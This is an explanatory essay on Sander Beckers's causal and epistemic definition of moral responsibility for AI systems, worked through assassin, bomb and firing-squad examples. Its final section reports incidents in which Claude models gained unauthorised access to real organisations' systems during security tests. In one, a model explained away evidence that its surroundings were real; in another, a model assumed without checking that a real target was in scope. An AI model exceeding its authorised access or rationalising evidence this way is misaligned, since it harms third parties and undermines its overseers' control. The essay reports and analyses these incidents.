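# Sander Beckers on when an AI system is morally responsible for an outcome

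## What does Beckers mean by the responsibility of an AI system?

Sander Beckers is a philosopher and computer scientist at University College London who mainly studies actual causation, the relation between two particular events when one caused the other. The curriculum vitae on his *Talks* page lists master's degrees in philosophy and mathematics and a doctorate in computer science, all from the University of Leuven.

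In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Beckers defines when an agent is morally responsible for an outcome of something it did. He wants people to be able to apply the definition to an AI system's decisions, so it can require only a minimal kind of agency. He also wants AI systems to be able to use it when deciding what to do, so a programmer must be able to write it into the system. In slides of the same title (2023), Beckers includes regulators and AI systems that evaluate other AI systems among the likely users. He cautions that anyone applying the definition needs at least partial knowledge of a causal model, which describes which things in the situation depend on which others, and how. That knowledge would be hard to get for a trading program in a live market.

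### One outcome of one action

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on AI, distinguishes several senses of "responsible" using the case of a scientist who drops a glass tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly got in her eye, she is only causally responsible. If she dropped the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, and others may rightly condemn or punish her. Her job also gives her a role responsibility, the duty to keep the laboratory safe.

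Beckers means responsibility for one particular outcome, grounded in one choice by one agent. His definition does not cover role responsibility, such as a captain's for everything that happens on the ship or a parent's for what a child does, whether or not they caused it. It is also not meant for the drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash derives from an earlier decision to drink. When only one outcome is considered, intending it and foreseeing it are equivalent, as Beckers (2019) had already noted in *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, so the definition does not depend on what the system was trying to achieve.

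Responsibility in this sense is weaker than blame or praise, and both require it. An agent can be responsible for an outcome that is good, bad or trivial. Beckers leaves the goodness of the outcome, and what the agent would have had to give up to act otherwise, to a later theory of blame. His notion therefore falls somewhere between the chapter's causal and moral senses. It requires more than causing an outcome through bad luck, as the stumbling scientist does, but it does not by itself make anyone a candidate for punishment.

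### The schema and its circle

Every definition that Beckers considers fits one general schema. An agent that performs an action is responsible for an outcome if it meets these conditions:

- **Control:** the agent had control over the action.
- **Causal:** the action caused the outcome.
- **Epistemic:** the agent believes that it could have avoided being responsible for the outcome by performing some alternative action.

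The epistemic condition is there because people cause many things for which nobody would hold them responsible. For example, a hotel guest who causes a short circuit by flipping a light switch is not responsible for it, because the guest could not have known that this would happen.

As it stands, the schema is circular because it explains responsibility by a belief about avoiding responsibility. Nobody could use it to decide a case without already knowing what responsibility is. Beckers leaves it circular on purpose, because there are different ways to remove the circularity and each gives a different theory. One theory could require the agent to believe that some alternative would not have resulted in the outcome. Another could require only the belief that some alternative would not have *caused* the outcome, which is weaker because the outcome may still happen through another cause.

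The rival theories below fill the gap in the schema with the condition that the agent failed to make some probability as low as it could. This condition fits the schema because it is necessary for responsibility, so an agent that knows of an action with a lower probability knows that it could have avoided meeting the condition and therefore avoided responsibility. The schema does not specify which probability matters.

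### Two assassins in a causal model

Beckers states all of this in causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that fix each variable's value from the values of others, so that one can compute what an intervention would change. His first example has two snipers who fire at the same victim, and whose bullets pierce the victim's heart at exactly the same moment. Let A1 be 1 if the first assassin shoots and 0 if not, let A2 do the same for the second, and let V be 1 if the victim dies. Either bullet is enough, so the model needs a single equation:

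V = A1 or A2

The equation determines what happened only together with the context, the background facts outside the model that fix the remaining values. Here the context makes both assassins shoot, so A1 = 1, A2 = 1 and V = 1. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its equation with a chosen value, keeps the other equations and computes the result. If A1 is set to 0 in this context, the victim still dies, because A2 is still 1. Setting both to 0 gives V = 0. Influence runs only from the right-hand side of an equation to the left, so an intervention that kept the victim alive would not stop the assassins from shooting.

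The case is a useful test because each assassin seems plainly responsible, even though neither could have saved the victim alone. If an assassin were responsible only when the victim would have lived had that assassin not fired, neither would be responsible.

Beckers represents an agent's beliefs by its "epistemic state", the probabilities it assigns, before acting, to the different ways the world may work and the different contexts it may be in. Suppose the first assassin thinks the second is 90 per cent likely to shoot. The first assassin then believes that shooting will kill the victim with probability 1, and that the victim will die with probability 0.9 without that shot.

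An agent's epistemic state can be wrong, as in an example from Beckers's 2019 slides. Jones dislikes a hospital patient and injects the patient with a medicine, knowing that it will set off a fatal allergic reaction. Jones does not know that the patient has a lethal disease and is about to die anyway. In Jones's model the patient dies only if injected, although in the true model the patient dies either way. The formal definition has to include both models because the epistemic condition uses Jones's and the causal condition uses the true one.

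### Two ways of filling in the schema

The most influential formal account before Beckers's is that of Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2012), or BvH. As Beckers restates it, an agent is responsible if its action was a necessary member of a set of actual conditions that guaranteed the outcome, and if the agent believed that another action was less likely to cause the outcome. Both assassins qualify, since shooting would certainly cause the death and holding fire would not cause it at all. BvH comes from game theory, where a function maps the players' strategies directly to the outcome. The account therefore cannot represent indirect causes, such as a shot that kills by way of a bullet that arrives before another. Beckers acknowledges in a footnote that games played out move by move might do better. His 2023 restatement also drops a restriction he included in his 2019 summary of BvH, that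 only "reasonable" alternatives count, so any alternative will do, however great the sacrifice it requires.

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (HK, 2018) use causal models and add utilities, which are numbers for how much an agent values each outcome. They define blameworthiness and intention but don't explicitly define moral responsibility, so Beckers assembles a definition from their parts. Under this definition, an agent is responsible if its action caused the outcome, in the sense of causation that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and if another action would have made the outcome itself less likely. The assassin who thinks the other has a 90 per cent chance of shooting meets the second condition, because holding fire would have lowered the probability of death from 1 to 0.9, but an assassin who is certain that the other will shoot does not. Beckers's own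 definition combines the two accounts. An agent should first make the outcome as unlikely as it can and then, among the actions that do this equally well, choose one that is least likely to cause the outcome.

### Control, and whether a machine can be responsible at all

Philosophers debate at length what control over an action requires, because the question involves free will and determinism. Beckers avoids these issues by proposing that a current AI system counts as controlling any action that results from the correct operation of its program. His model represents the system's action as a variable with several possible values, and assumes that a system that is running successfully determines which value the variable takes.

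The control requirement excludes very little. If a hardware fault turns the wheel of a self-driving car, the car had no control over the turn. But if its vision network runs exactly as its engineers built it and misses a pedestrian, the car did have control, in Beckers's sense, over driving on. A working thermostat also meets the requirement. It isn't responsible for a cold house because it fails the epistemic condition, since it doesn't assign probabilities to anything.

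List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, requires more. For List, a system has free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent with goals and beliefs, alternatives to choose from, and control over what it does. Control means that the system's goals and beliefs make the difference to its actions, so that it would not have acted as it did without them, and with them would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. A chess computer does not meet these conditions, because a mechanical rule that leads from one position to the next explains its behaviour just as well. List thinks that more complex systems could have free will, but that moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. Great apes plausibly have free will in this sense but largely lack that capacity.

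The fullest recent case against responsible machines is Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which is about large language models. It mentions Beckers only in passing, but its conclusion bears directly on his project. Keshet holds that a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to what it does, then answer for it, justify it or take it back. For that, the agent's states must mean something to the agent itself. When someone sees a dog in a yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought is about the dog for the thinker. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who read it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but isn't mistaken about anything. The agent must also be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. They compute a probability for each possible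 next token, a word or piece of a word, and one token is drawn from that distribution. In Keshet's view, the randomness of the draw adds variety but doesn't make the model the author of its output, and even a model that produces several lines of reasoning and keeps the most consistent one is selecting by statistics, not weighing reasons.

Part of this rests on an outdated description of how language models are trained. Keshet writes that sampling plays no part in training, but developers now routinely train language models by reinforcement learning on outputs the models have sampled. A larger problem is that a low-level description does not rule out a higher-level one. As List points out, people are also biophysical systems in which neurons fire, and we still explain their votes by their preferences. Keshet replies that the right functional organisation does not show that a system's states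 mean anything to the system. That may be so, but there is no agreed test for whether they do, and the argument about language models is then an argument about the nature of meaning.

Another objection, in the Cambridge chapter, is that an agent can be morally responsible only if praise and punishment can affect it, physically or mentally. On this view, it is absurd to hold today's machines responsible, because neither affects them. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that even a robot with every capacity of a moral agent would lack autonomy, because of how it acquired those capacities.

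On the other side, Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that people have a reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. Blame cannot give a machine its just deserts, but they doubt that this is a valuable function of blame anyway. When pedestrians blame a self-driving car that prioritizes its passengers' speed over the safety of people on foot, they protest against that ranking and show one another which norms they hold. This works even if the car understands nothing, much as people can condemn slaveholders who died long ago. The usual objection to blaming those who do not deserve it is that blame hurts them. Altehenger and Menges think this objection mostly does not apply to machines, since blame does not seem to hurt them. The Cambridge chapter reaches the opposite conclusion from nearly the same fact.

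Such benefits go to the people who do the blaming, and they don't settle whether the car is to blame. The two philosophers treat that as a separate question. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, answer yes, using a theory that ties blameworthiness to the quality of will behind an action.

Much of this dispute does not affect Beckers's definition, because the definition does not cover what anyone deserves. It therefore does not depend on whether machines can suffer or whether blaming them is fair. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, even assumes that AI systems can never deserve blame simply for what they did, and argues that what people should value in holding one another responsible remains even so. Beckers can also answer Wasserziehr's worry, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, that treating AI as a moral agent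 helps its makers dodge responsibility. On his definition, one agent's responsibility does not reduce another's. Both assassins are responsible for the same death, and a developer can be responsible alongside the system, although showing this requires a separate analysis of the developer's own action and beliefs.

Beckers does not avoid the dispute over belief, because his epistemic condition requires that the system believe something. An engineer can read the beliefs of a planning program off the explicit probabilities it calculates, but cannot do this with a language model. If Keshet is right, any probabilities that people ascribe to a language model are like the thermometer's 22 degrees. One could still put the ascribed numbers into the formula and get a verdict, and a regulator may need no more than that, but Beckers gives no argument that the verdict would then concern *moral* responsibility.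 He also does not answer Hakli and Mäkelä's argument that the way a robot came to be as it is threatens its autonomy, since his control condition requires only that the program ran correctly.

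## When has the system's action caused the outcome?

The test for causation in many legal texts is whether the outcome would have happened without the action. If it would not have, philosophers say that the outcome counterfactually depends on the action. This test is too strict, since neither of the simultaneous assassins would count as a cause. Beckers compares four definitions meant to improve on it and adopts the one he calls Counterfactual NESS, or CNESS, for his causal condition.

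### Four definitions

Three of the four build on the legal scholar Richard Wright's idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). A set of conditions is sufficient for an outcome if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables in the model take. An event is a *direct NESS* cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. Each of the simultaneous shots is a direct NESS cause of the death, because it guarantees the death by itself, and removing it leaves an empty set, which does not guarantee it.

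A direct NESS cause works in a single step. Wright also recognised causes that work through intermediate events, so an event is a *NESS* cause if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from it to the outcome. The variables in the chain form a path.

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, put Wright's idea into causal models and added a requirement that a cause must make a difference. In an earlier definition, he and Joost Vennekens had required that some alternative would not have NESS-caused the outcome at all. That asks too much when a backup is waiting. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots the victim, and a supervisor would have done so if the trainee had lost his nerve. Not shooting would also have NESS-caused the death, by way of the supervisor, so on the earlier definition the trainee's shot is not a cause. CNESS requires only that the alternative would not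 have worked along the same path. In full, X = x *CNESS-causes* Y = y in a model M and context u if:

1. X = x NESS-causes Y = y along some path p in (M, u); and
2. X has a possible value x′ such that, after an intervention that sets X to x′, X = x′ does not NESS-cause Y = y along any subpath of p.

A subpath of p is a path whose variables all belong to p, so p is a subpath of itself.

The fourth definition is the modified Halpern–Pearl or *HP* definition, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner favour. An event is an HP cause if the outcome would have been different without it, with suitably chosen other variables held at their actual values. A combination of events can also be an HP cause if no smaller part of it passes the test alone. Halpern suggests treating every member of such a combination as a cause. The simultaneous shots are causes in this way, because the victim would have survived only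 if neither shot had been fired.

### The faster assassin

Now let Assassin 1 be slightly faster. His bullet kills the victim, who collapses and so dodges the bullet of Assassin 2. Philosophers call this late preemption. The model needs a variable for each bullet, with BH1 = 1 if the first assassin's bullet hits and BH2 = 1 if the second's does:

V = BH1 or BH2; BH1 = A1; BH2 = A2 and not BH1

Both assassins shoot, but only the first assassin's bullet hits the victim, who dies (BH1 = 1, BH2 = 0 and V = 1). Clearly, only the first assassin caused the death.

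Direct NESS fails to count the first assassin's shot as a cause of the death. The shot does not guarantee the death by itself, because an intervention could still stop both bullets from hitting. Every set of actual conditions that guarantees the death contains BH1 = 1, which is sufficient alone, so his shot is never a necessary member of such a set.

The other definitions find him:

- **NESS:** his shot directly NESS-causes his bullet to hit, and the hit directly NESS-causes the death. The path is A1, BH1, V.
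- **CNESS:** if he had not shot, his bullet would not have hit, the other bullet would have hit, and the victim would have died of that. Not shooting would therefore have NESS-caused the death too, but along A1, BH1, BH2, V. This is not a subpath of A1, BH1, V, because it includes BH2. His shot is a CNESS cause.
- **HP:** hold BH2 at its actual value of 0. Without the first assassin's shot, neither bullet hits and the victim lives.

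None of the four definitions makes the second assassin's shot a cause of the death.

CNESS and NESS differ when Assassin 1 holds fire and the second assassin therefore kills the victim. Under NESS, Assassin 1's *not* shooting is a cause of the death, along the longer path just described. Beckers calls this absurd and shows how it could lead to a false verdict of responsibility. Suppose Assassin 1 mistakenly thinks that he is holding a flare gun and that firing it would make the victim duck. He believes he could have prevented the death, so he would be responsible for it if NESS were the causal condition. Under CNESS, his holding fire is not a cause. Shooting would have NESS-caused the death along A1, BH1, V, which is a subpath of the longer path, so holding fire fails the second clause. Holding fire is not an HP cause either.

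Considering paths also settles a "Frankfurt case", a type of example philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for what they could not avoid. Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black would otherwise have manipulated Jones into shooting Smith. The poisoning is a cause of the death under NESS, CNESS and HP, but under BvH Black's unused plan is also a cause, because BvH uses a single equation over strategies.

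### The case against HP

Both CNESS and HP handle the assassins example, so Beckers needs other examples to choose between them. He takes one from Halpern and Pearl in which A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and fires his own gun, killing a prisoner. The equation for the death is D = (A and B) or C. Halpern and Pearl say that A's loading is not a cause of the death, given that B did not shoot.

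Beckers agrees, then changes the example so that C fires only if B does not (C = not B). The gun that A loaded still never goes off, yet loading it is now an HP cause. If only A's action changes, C still shoots the prisoner. If only B's action changes, B shoots the prisoner with the loaded gun. If both change, B fires an empty gun and C does not fire, so the prisoner survives. The combination "A loads and B does not shoot" is therefore an HP cause, and A's loading is part of it. Under NESS and CNESS, A's loading is not a cause in either version, because it could help guarantee the death only together with B's shooting, which did not happen.

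One could reply that the new link between B and C changes what A did. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) allows that others may be more tolerant than he is about such cases, but objects that the HP verdicts are inconsistent. Suppose that B and C both shoot. If B's shot does not depend on C's, A's loading of the gun is an HP cause of the death. If B shoots if and only if C does, A's loading is not an HP cause, although the gun A loaded still fires at the prisoner.

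The second counterexample comes from Rosenberg and Glymour's review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*. A gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at the same time. Suppose there is one henchman, who shoots if and only if the leader does, and either shot is enough to kill. The leader's shot is an HP cause, because without it nobody shoots. The henchman's shot is not an HP cause, because without it the leader's shot still kills the victim. The two shots together don't qualify either, because the combination must be minimal and the leader's shot passes the test alone. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result". Under CNESS both shots are causes, because each guarantees the death by itself and not shooting would not guarantee it.

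### Halpern's replies

Rosenberg and Glymour report a personal communication in which Halpern accepted the verdict on the bare causal structure. They object to the verdict when the structure describes people, but accept it when the structure describes a machine. If one stuck component makes a second one malfunction, the repair is to replace the first.

Halpern's book also proposes normality conditions, which limit the counterfactual situations that can show something is a cause. For instance, a situation might have to be at least as normal as what actually happened. Rosenberg and Glymour apply these conditions to the gang example and find that they fail or give no clear answer. Making obedience uncertain does not help, because the probability that the henchman's action is a cause is still zero.

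Halpern gives a more general reply in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2018), which discusses the 2005 version of the HP definition. He holds that an event is a cause only relative to a model, and that there is not necessarily one right model. He thinks this is an advantage because it turns disputes about causes into disputes about which model better represents the situation. He has answered another counterexample in a similar way. Five people on a ranch vote under a complicated rule, and the two votes for a round-up prevail. Under the HP definition, all five votes are causes, including the three against. Beckers reports that Halpern agrees only the two votes in favour should count as causes, and argues for adding variables to the model until the definition gives that result.

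Adding a variable for each bullet to the models of the loader and the gang, as in the model of late preemption, answers both of the counterexamples above. In the loader case, one can then hold fixed that no bullet from B's gun hit the prisoner. Changing B's decision is now enough to save the prisoner, because C does not fire. B's not shooting is therefore an HP cause by itself, so A's loading is no longer part of a minimal combination. In the gang case, removing both the henchman's shot and the leader's bullet hitting the victim saves the victim, but removing only one does not, so the henchman's shot becomes part of an HP cause.

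The case against HP is therefore weaker than Beckers suggests. CNESS still has the advantage of giving the right verdicts without the extra variables. This matters because programmers are supposed to build the definition into a system, and they may not know which variables are missing.

### Beckers's later definition

Beckers (2025) has since redefined actual causation in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*. He starts from the view that causal statements are useful for communicating and learning a causal model. If people are not fully confident in their model, they should also consider simpler versions of it. He proposes that X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if Y counterfactually depends on X in some *structural simplification* of the model.

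In a model's graph, each variable has an arrow coming from every variable in its equation. Simplifying the model means deleting some of these arrows. The shortened equation then allows every value that the original could have given for some value of the deleted input. An arrow can be deleted only if no indirect route remains between the two variables and the remaining inputs, at their actual values, still guarantee what actually happened.

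In late preemption, the restrictions allow us to delete the arrow from BH2 to V. The victim then dies if the first bullet hits, and may live or die if it does not. If the first assassin had held fire, the victim *might* have lived, so his shot is an actual cause. The second assassin's shot is not, because every allowed simplification disconnects it from the death.

Beckers reports that the new verdicts are almost identical to those of a definition he gave in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*. That definition differs from CNESS, though both start from Wright's idea. On the 2021 definition, a cause must, together with other actual conditions, guarantee the outcome through a network of intermediate variables that take their actual values, and some alternative must fail to guarantee the outcome through any part of that network. In 2021 Beckers called CNESS in many ways a simplification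 of this definition and left their exact relation open. In the 2023 paper he only conjectured that every CNESS cause is also a cause on the 2021 definition, but not the reverse, so the agreement he reports in 2025 is no evidence about CNESS.

The 2021 and 2025 definitions also seem to disagree about the obedient gang, although Beckers writes that they agree on all the examples in the 2021 paper, which include it. On the 2021 definition, the henchman's shot is a cause of the death, but a calculation with the 2025 definition gives the opposite result. The death depends on the leader's shot, and simplifications preserve such dependence, so some route from the leader's shot to the death must remain. The first restriction then rules out deleting the direct arrow between them. While that arrow is there, the leader's shot guarantees the death whatever the henchman does, so the henchman's shot is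 not a cause. As with HP, adding a separate variable for the leader's bullet reverses the verdict.

*Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers 2026) places CNESS on a spectrum between two traditions. Regularity accounts define a cause as a member of a set of actual conditions that was minimally sufficient for the effect, given the laws. Counterfactual accounts define causation by what would have happened without the cause. The paper mainly criticises seven definitions by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, and Beckers calls it "highly questionable" to reject a definition because it gives the wrong verdict on a single example. People disagree about many of these verdicts, and he thinks one might want a more systematic foundation than intuition. His 2023 argument for CNESS over HP relies largely on such verdicts, although he refers readers to the 2020 paper for a more general defence.

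### A problem when the assassin would have missed

Beckers says the 2021 definition gets one case wrong that the 2025 definition gets right. Suzy, who is not always accurate, does not throw a rock at a bottle, and Billy's rock breaks it. The 2021 definition can count her not throwing as a cause of the bottle's breaking. Beckers notes that this happens only if her accuracy is an endogenous variable, one that the model itself contains and that an intervention can change, rather than part of the context. He considers this arguably not the best way to model the case.

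The same test is worth running on CNESS. Let Assassin 1 hold fire while Assassin 2 shoots, and let C1 be 1 if a shot from the first assassin would be accurate and 0 if not. The equation for his bullet becomes BH1 = A1 and C1, and the others stay as they were. In either case BH1 = 0, BH2 = 1 and V = 1. Holding fire guarantees that the first bullet does not hit, which lets the second bullet hit, which kills the victim. It is therefore a NESS cause along A1, BH1, BH2, V, and the verdict depends on what shooting would have done:

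- **If C1 = 1,** shooting would have made the first bullet hit and kill the victim. It would have NESS-caused the death along A1, BH1, V, which is a subpath. Holding fire is not a CNESS cause, as it should be.
- **If C1 = 0,** the first bullet would have missed anyway. The inaccuracy guarantees the miss by itself, so shooting would not have been a necessary member of any sufficient set for it. Shooting would not have NESS-caused the death along any path, and holding fire is therefore a CNESS cause of the death.

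The second verdict is plainly wrong. If the assassin had fired, the same bullet would have killed the same victim. CNESS requires the alternative to play a different causal role, and here the alternative meets that requirement only because it plays no causal role at all. The error disappears if C1 is part of the context, because the context alone then guarantees the miss. Under the HP and 2025 definitions, holding fire is not a cause for either value of C1. Under the 2021 definition it is a cause for both, so the case with C1 = 1 confirms the second half of Beckers's conjecture, that not every cause under the 2021 definition is a CNESS cause.

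So CNESS does not fully remove the problem that led Beckers to reject NESS. Suppose again that the first assassin mistakes his rifle for a flare gun and holds fire, and that the rifle's sights are so far off that he would have missed if he had fired. He believes that firing would have saved the victim, and his holding fire is a CNESS cause of the death. On Beckers's definition he is responsible for the death, although nothing he could have done would have made a difference.

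Engineers cannot easily avoid this by leaving such variables out, since a model of a machine should include whether its components work. They could move that fact into the context, but they would need a rule for which facts belong there. They could also use another definition of causation, which the responsibility schema allows. HP and the 2025 definition count the henchman as a cause only if the model includes the extra bullet variables, but in these examples adding accurate detail corrects their mistakes, while it introduces a mistake into CNESS. Until there is a rule for choosing the variables, a regulator who uses the causal condition should check whether its verdict stays the same under reasonable changes to the model.

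## What must the system have believed?

BvH's epistemic condition concerns the probability of causing the outcome, and HK's concerns the probability of the outcome itself. The two conditions usually agree. Beckers notes that they would be equivalent if causing an outcome only meant raising its probability. He tests them on a case where they conflict.

### A bomb with two switches

Two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb with three detonators. The first detonator works if only Assassin 1's switch is on, the second if only Assassin 2's switch is on, and the third whenever Assassin 1's switch is on. In equations:

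B = D1 or D2 or D3; D1 = S1 and not S2; D2 = S2 and not S1; D3 = S1

Assassin 2 thinks that Assassin 1 is 60 per cent likely to turn on S1. He turns on S2, which guarantees an explosion. Assassin 1 leaves S1 off, so the second detonator sets off the bomb. Before acting, Assassin 2 faced these possibilities:

| S2 (his switch) | S1 (the other switch) | Probability of S1 | Working detonators | Explosion? | Does his choice cause it? |
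|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.6 | D3 | yes | no |
| on | off | 0.4 | D2 | yes | yes |
| off | on | 0.6 | D1 and D3 | yes | yes |
| off | off | 0.4 | none | no | no |

Turning on his switch raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1 but lowers the probability that he causes it from 0.6 to 0.4. In the third row, surprisingly, leaving the switch off counts as a cause because the first detonator works only if S2 is off. The third detonator would have set off the bomb anyway, but the first is still a cause too. Beckers gets the same numbers with NESS, CNESS and HP causation.

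Assassin 2 is therefore not responsible under BvH's condition, since he chose the action that was less likely to cause the explosion, but he is responsible under HK's. Beckers agrees with HK, because Assassin 2 knowingly made the explosion more likely, and the bomb would not have exploded if he had left his switch off.

The example does not refute BvH in its original form, where a single equation leads from the players' choices to the outcome. Without the detonators, the equations reduce to B = S1 or S2. Turning on S2 is then always a cause of the explosion and leaving it off never is, so Assassin 2 is responsible after all. The bad verdict arises only from combining BvH's condition with a definition of causation that recognises indirect causes. But the example of the faster assassin shows that such a definition is needed, so BvH's condition is inadequate on its own.

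### A firing squad without doubts

HK's condition fails in a different case. Ten trained members of a firing squad shoot a prisoner. Each is certain that the others will kill him, so each puts the probability of his death at 1 whether or not they fire themselves. None of them could have lowered that probability, so on HK's condition none of them is responsible. Beckers calls this unacceptable. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had reached the same conclusion about an agent who knows that the outcome will happen anyway and still chooses to cause it.

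Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, noticed a similar problem. If too many fishermen overfish, the stocks collapse. A fisherman who expects nearly all the others to overfish can hardly change the result, so his degree of blameworthiness is low. Each of N fishermen might then have a degree of blameworthiness much lower than 1/N, the share that seems right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this "somewhat disconcerting". They suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, which could have prevented the collapse, and then dividing the blame among the members.

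Beckers does not need such a group agent, because each squad member could have avoided causing the death by holding fire, without making the death more likely. In his 2023 slides, Beckers draws one lesson from each case: preventing the outcome matters more than avoiding causing it, but avoiding causing it also matters.

### The definition

Beckers's Definition 10 puts these lessons in order of priority. An agent who performs A = a is *responsible* for O = o, given the true model M, the context u and the agent's epistemic state, if:

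- **Causal condition:** A = a CNESS-causes O = o in (M, u).
- **Epistemic condition:** there is an alternative action a′ for which one of the following holds:
  1. P(a) > P(a′)
  2. P(a) = P(a′) and C(a) > C(a′)

Here P(a) is how likely the agent thought the outcome would be if it did a, and C(a) is how likely it thought a would CNESS-cause the outcome. P(a′) and C(a′) are the corresponding probabilities for the alternative action, a′.

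Assassin 2 meets the first clause, because the probability of the explosion was 1 with his switch on and 0.6 with it off. If he had left his switch off and Assassin 1 had turned on the other, he would have been a cause of the explosion but not responsible for it, since his only alternative would have made it more likely. The squad members meet the second clause, because for each of them death is equally likely whether or not they fire, but the probability of causing it is 1 if they fire and 0 if they do not.

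### Nearly equal probabilities

The second clause requires the two probabilities of the outcome to be exactly equal. Suppose a shooter knows that a better marksman will fire if he does not. He thinks the victim will certainly die if he abstains, and will die with probability 0.999 if he fires. If he fires and kills the victim, he meets neither clause, so he is not responsible. He would be responsible if he had thought his own aim was perfect, because the two probabilities would then be equal.

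A natural repair is to treat probabilities as equal when they differ by less than some small margin, but this would not separate the shooter from someone who had the same probabilities in mind and seems not to be responsible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who removes part of a cancer patient's lung because the doctor sees no other way to save the patient. The patient dies from the operation. Suppose the doctor thought that death was certain without surgery and 0.999 likely with it. Definition 10 does not make the doctor responsible for the death, which seems right, but any margin wide enough to make the shooter responsible would make the doctor responsible too. The difference is that the shooter wants the victim dead. Beckers does not use intention in this definition, although he mentions it as a possible ingredient of a later theory of blame.

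So there is good reason to keep the strict inequality in the first clause, but the exact equality still causes trouble in practice. If each squad member believes that the other nine each have an independent 10 per cent chance of missing, holding fire lowers the probability of death by one in a billion, so the first clause applies and the second is not needed. A system will almost never meet the second clause if it calculates probabilities to many decimal places, but will often meet it if it rounds them.

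### Any avoidable increase

The first clause sets no minimum increase in probability, so an increase of one in a billion is enough. This conflicts with an example from the opening of Beckers's paper. A train hits a car that is crossing the tracks illegally, and Beckers says the conductor is not responsible for the driver's death. But every conductor knows that trains sometimes hit cars. Driving the train caused this death, and it made such a death more likely than leaving the train in the station would have, so the conductor is responsible under Definition 10.

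Beckers could reply that the relevant choice comes later, when the car is already on the tracks, and that a conductor who brakes at once has made the death as unlikely as possible. This is true of the decision to brake, but the earlier decision to drive still meets both conditions. He could also say that the conductor's model leaves out such remote possibilities. In that case, only conductors who think about accidents are responsible.

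A better defence is that any minimum probability would excuse too much. Suppose a system takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing someone, and does so ten thousand times. About ten people will die. With a minimum of 1 per cent, the system would be responsible for none of these deaths. Since responsibility in Beckers's sense is weaker than blame, he can accept that people are slightly responsible for many things and leave the question of how bad the alternatives would have been to a theory of blame. This works for judging an action afterwards, but less well for a system that is supposed to use the definition to decide what to do. For example, a delivery robot that tried to avoid all responsibility for accidents would never make a delivery.

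### What the system should have known

Beckers introduces the epistemic condition by saying that the agent "should have been able to foresee" the possible result. The formal definition, however, uses only the probabilities the agent actually had. In the Bombing example, he adds that Assassin 2's estimate of 0.6 is reasonable, but Definition 10 doesn't require it to be.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the agent's own probabilities are sometimes the wrong ones to use. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely. A doctor may sincerely believe that a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. In the doctor's case, they would use the probabilities he should have had after reading them. Anyone applying their definition can use whichever probabilities seem most appropriate.

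Philosophers generally agree that ignorance does not excuse people who are to blame for it, but they disagree about when people are to blame. Some require that the agent knowingly did something wrong earlier. Others think it is enough that the agent could and should have noticed what it missed. Beckers can accommodate the first view but not the second. He can apply his definition to an earlier choice, such as the doctor's decision not to read the warnings, if the doctor realised that this was risky.

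The difference matters for current AI systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its steps.

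Suppose a model thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its surroundings are real. If they are, its action will certainly harm someone, while stopping would harm nobody. The action raises the probability of harm from 0 to 2 per cent, so under Definition 10 the model is responsible if the harm occurs. The definition sets no minimum increase, which is an advantage here because a minimum of 5 percentage points would have excused the model. But if a fair reading of the evidence would have put the chance at 80 per cent, the model's misreading has cut the increase, and with it the degree of responsibility, to a fortieth of what it would have been. If the model had convinced itself that the chance was zero, it would not be responsible at all.

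The problem is clearer in another of the incidents, in which Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise. Definition 10 has no condition about permission, so Opus 4.7 is responsible for whatever damage it expected to do. Other things being equal, it is more responsible than a model that explained the evidence away, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is still more concerned about Mythos 5, and rightly, because a system that explains away evidence can excuse almost anything it does.

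Mythos 5 did not choose to become biased, so looking for an earlier choice leads to its developer, Anthropic. Anthropic trained one version of the model with some exercises that taught it to respect boundaries and another without them. It released the second, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Whether Anthropic is responsible in Beckers's sense depends on what it believed at the time, when its tests had shown only a small decline.

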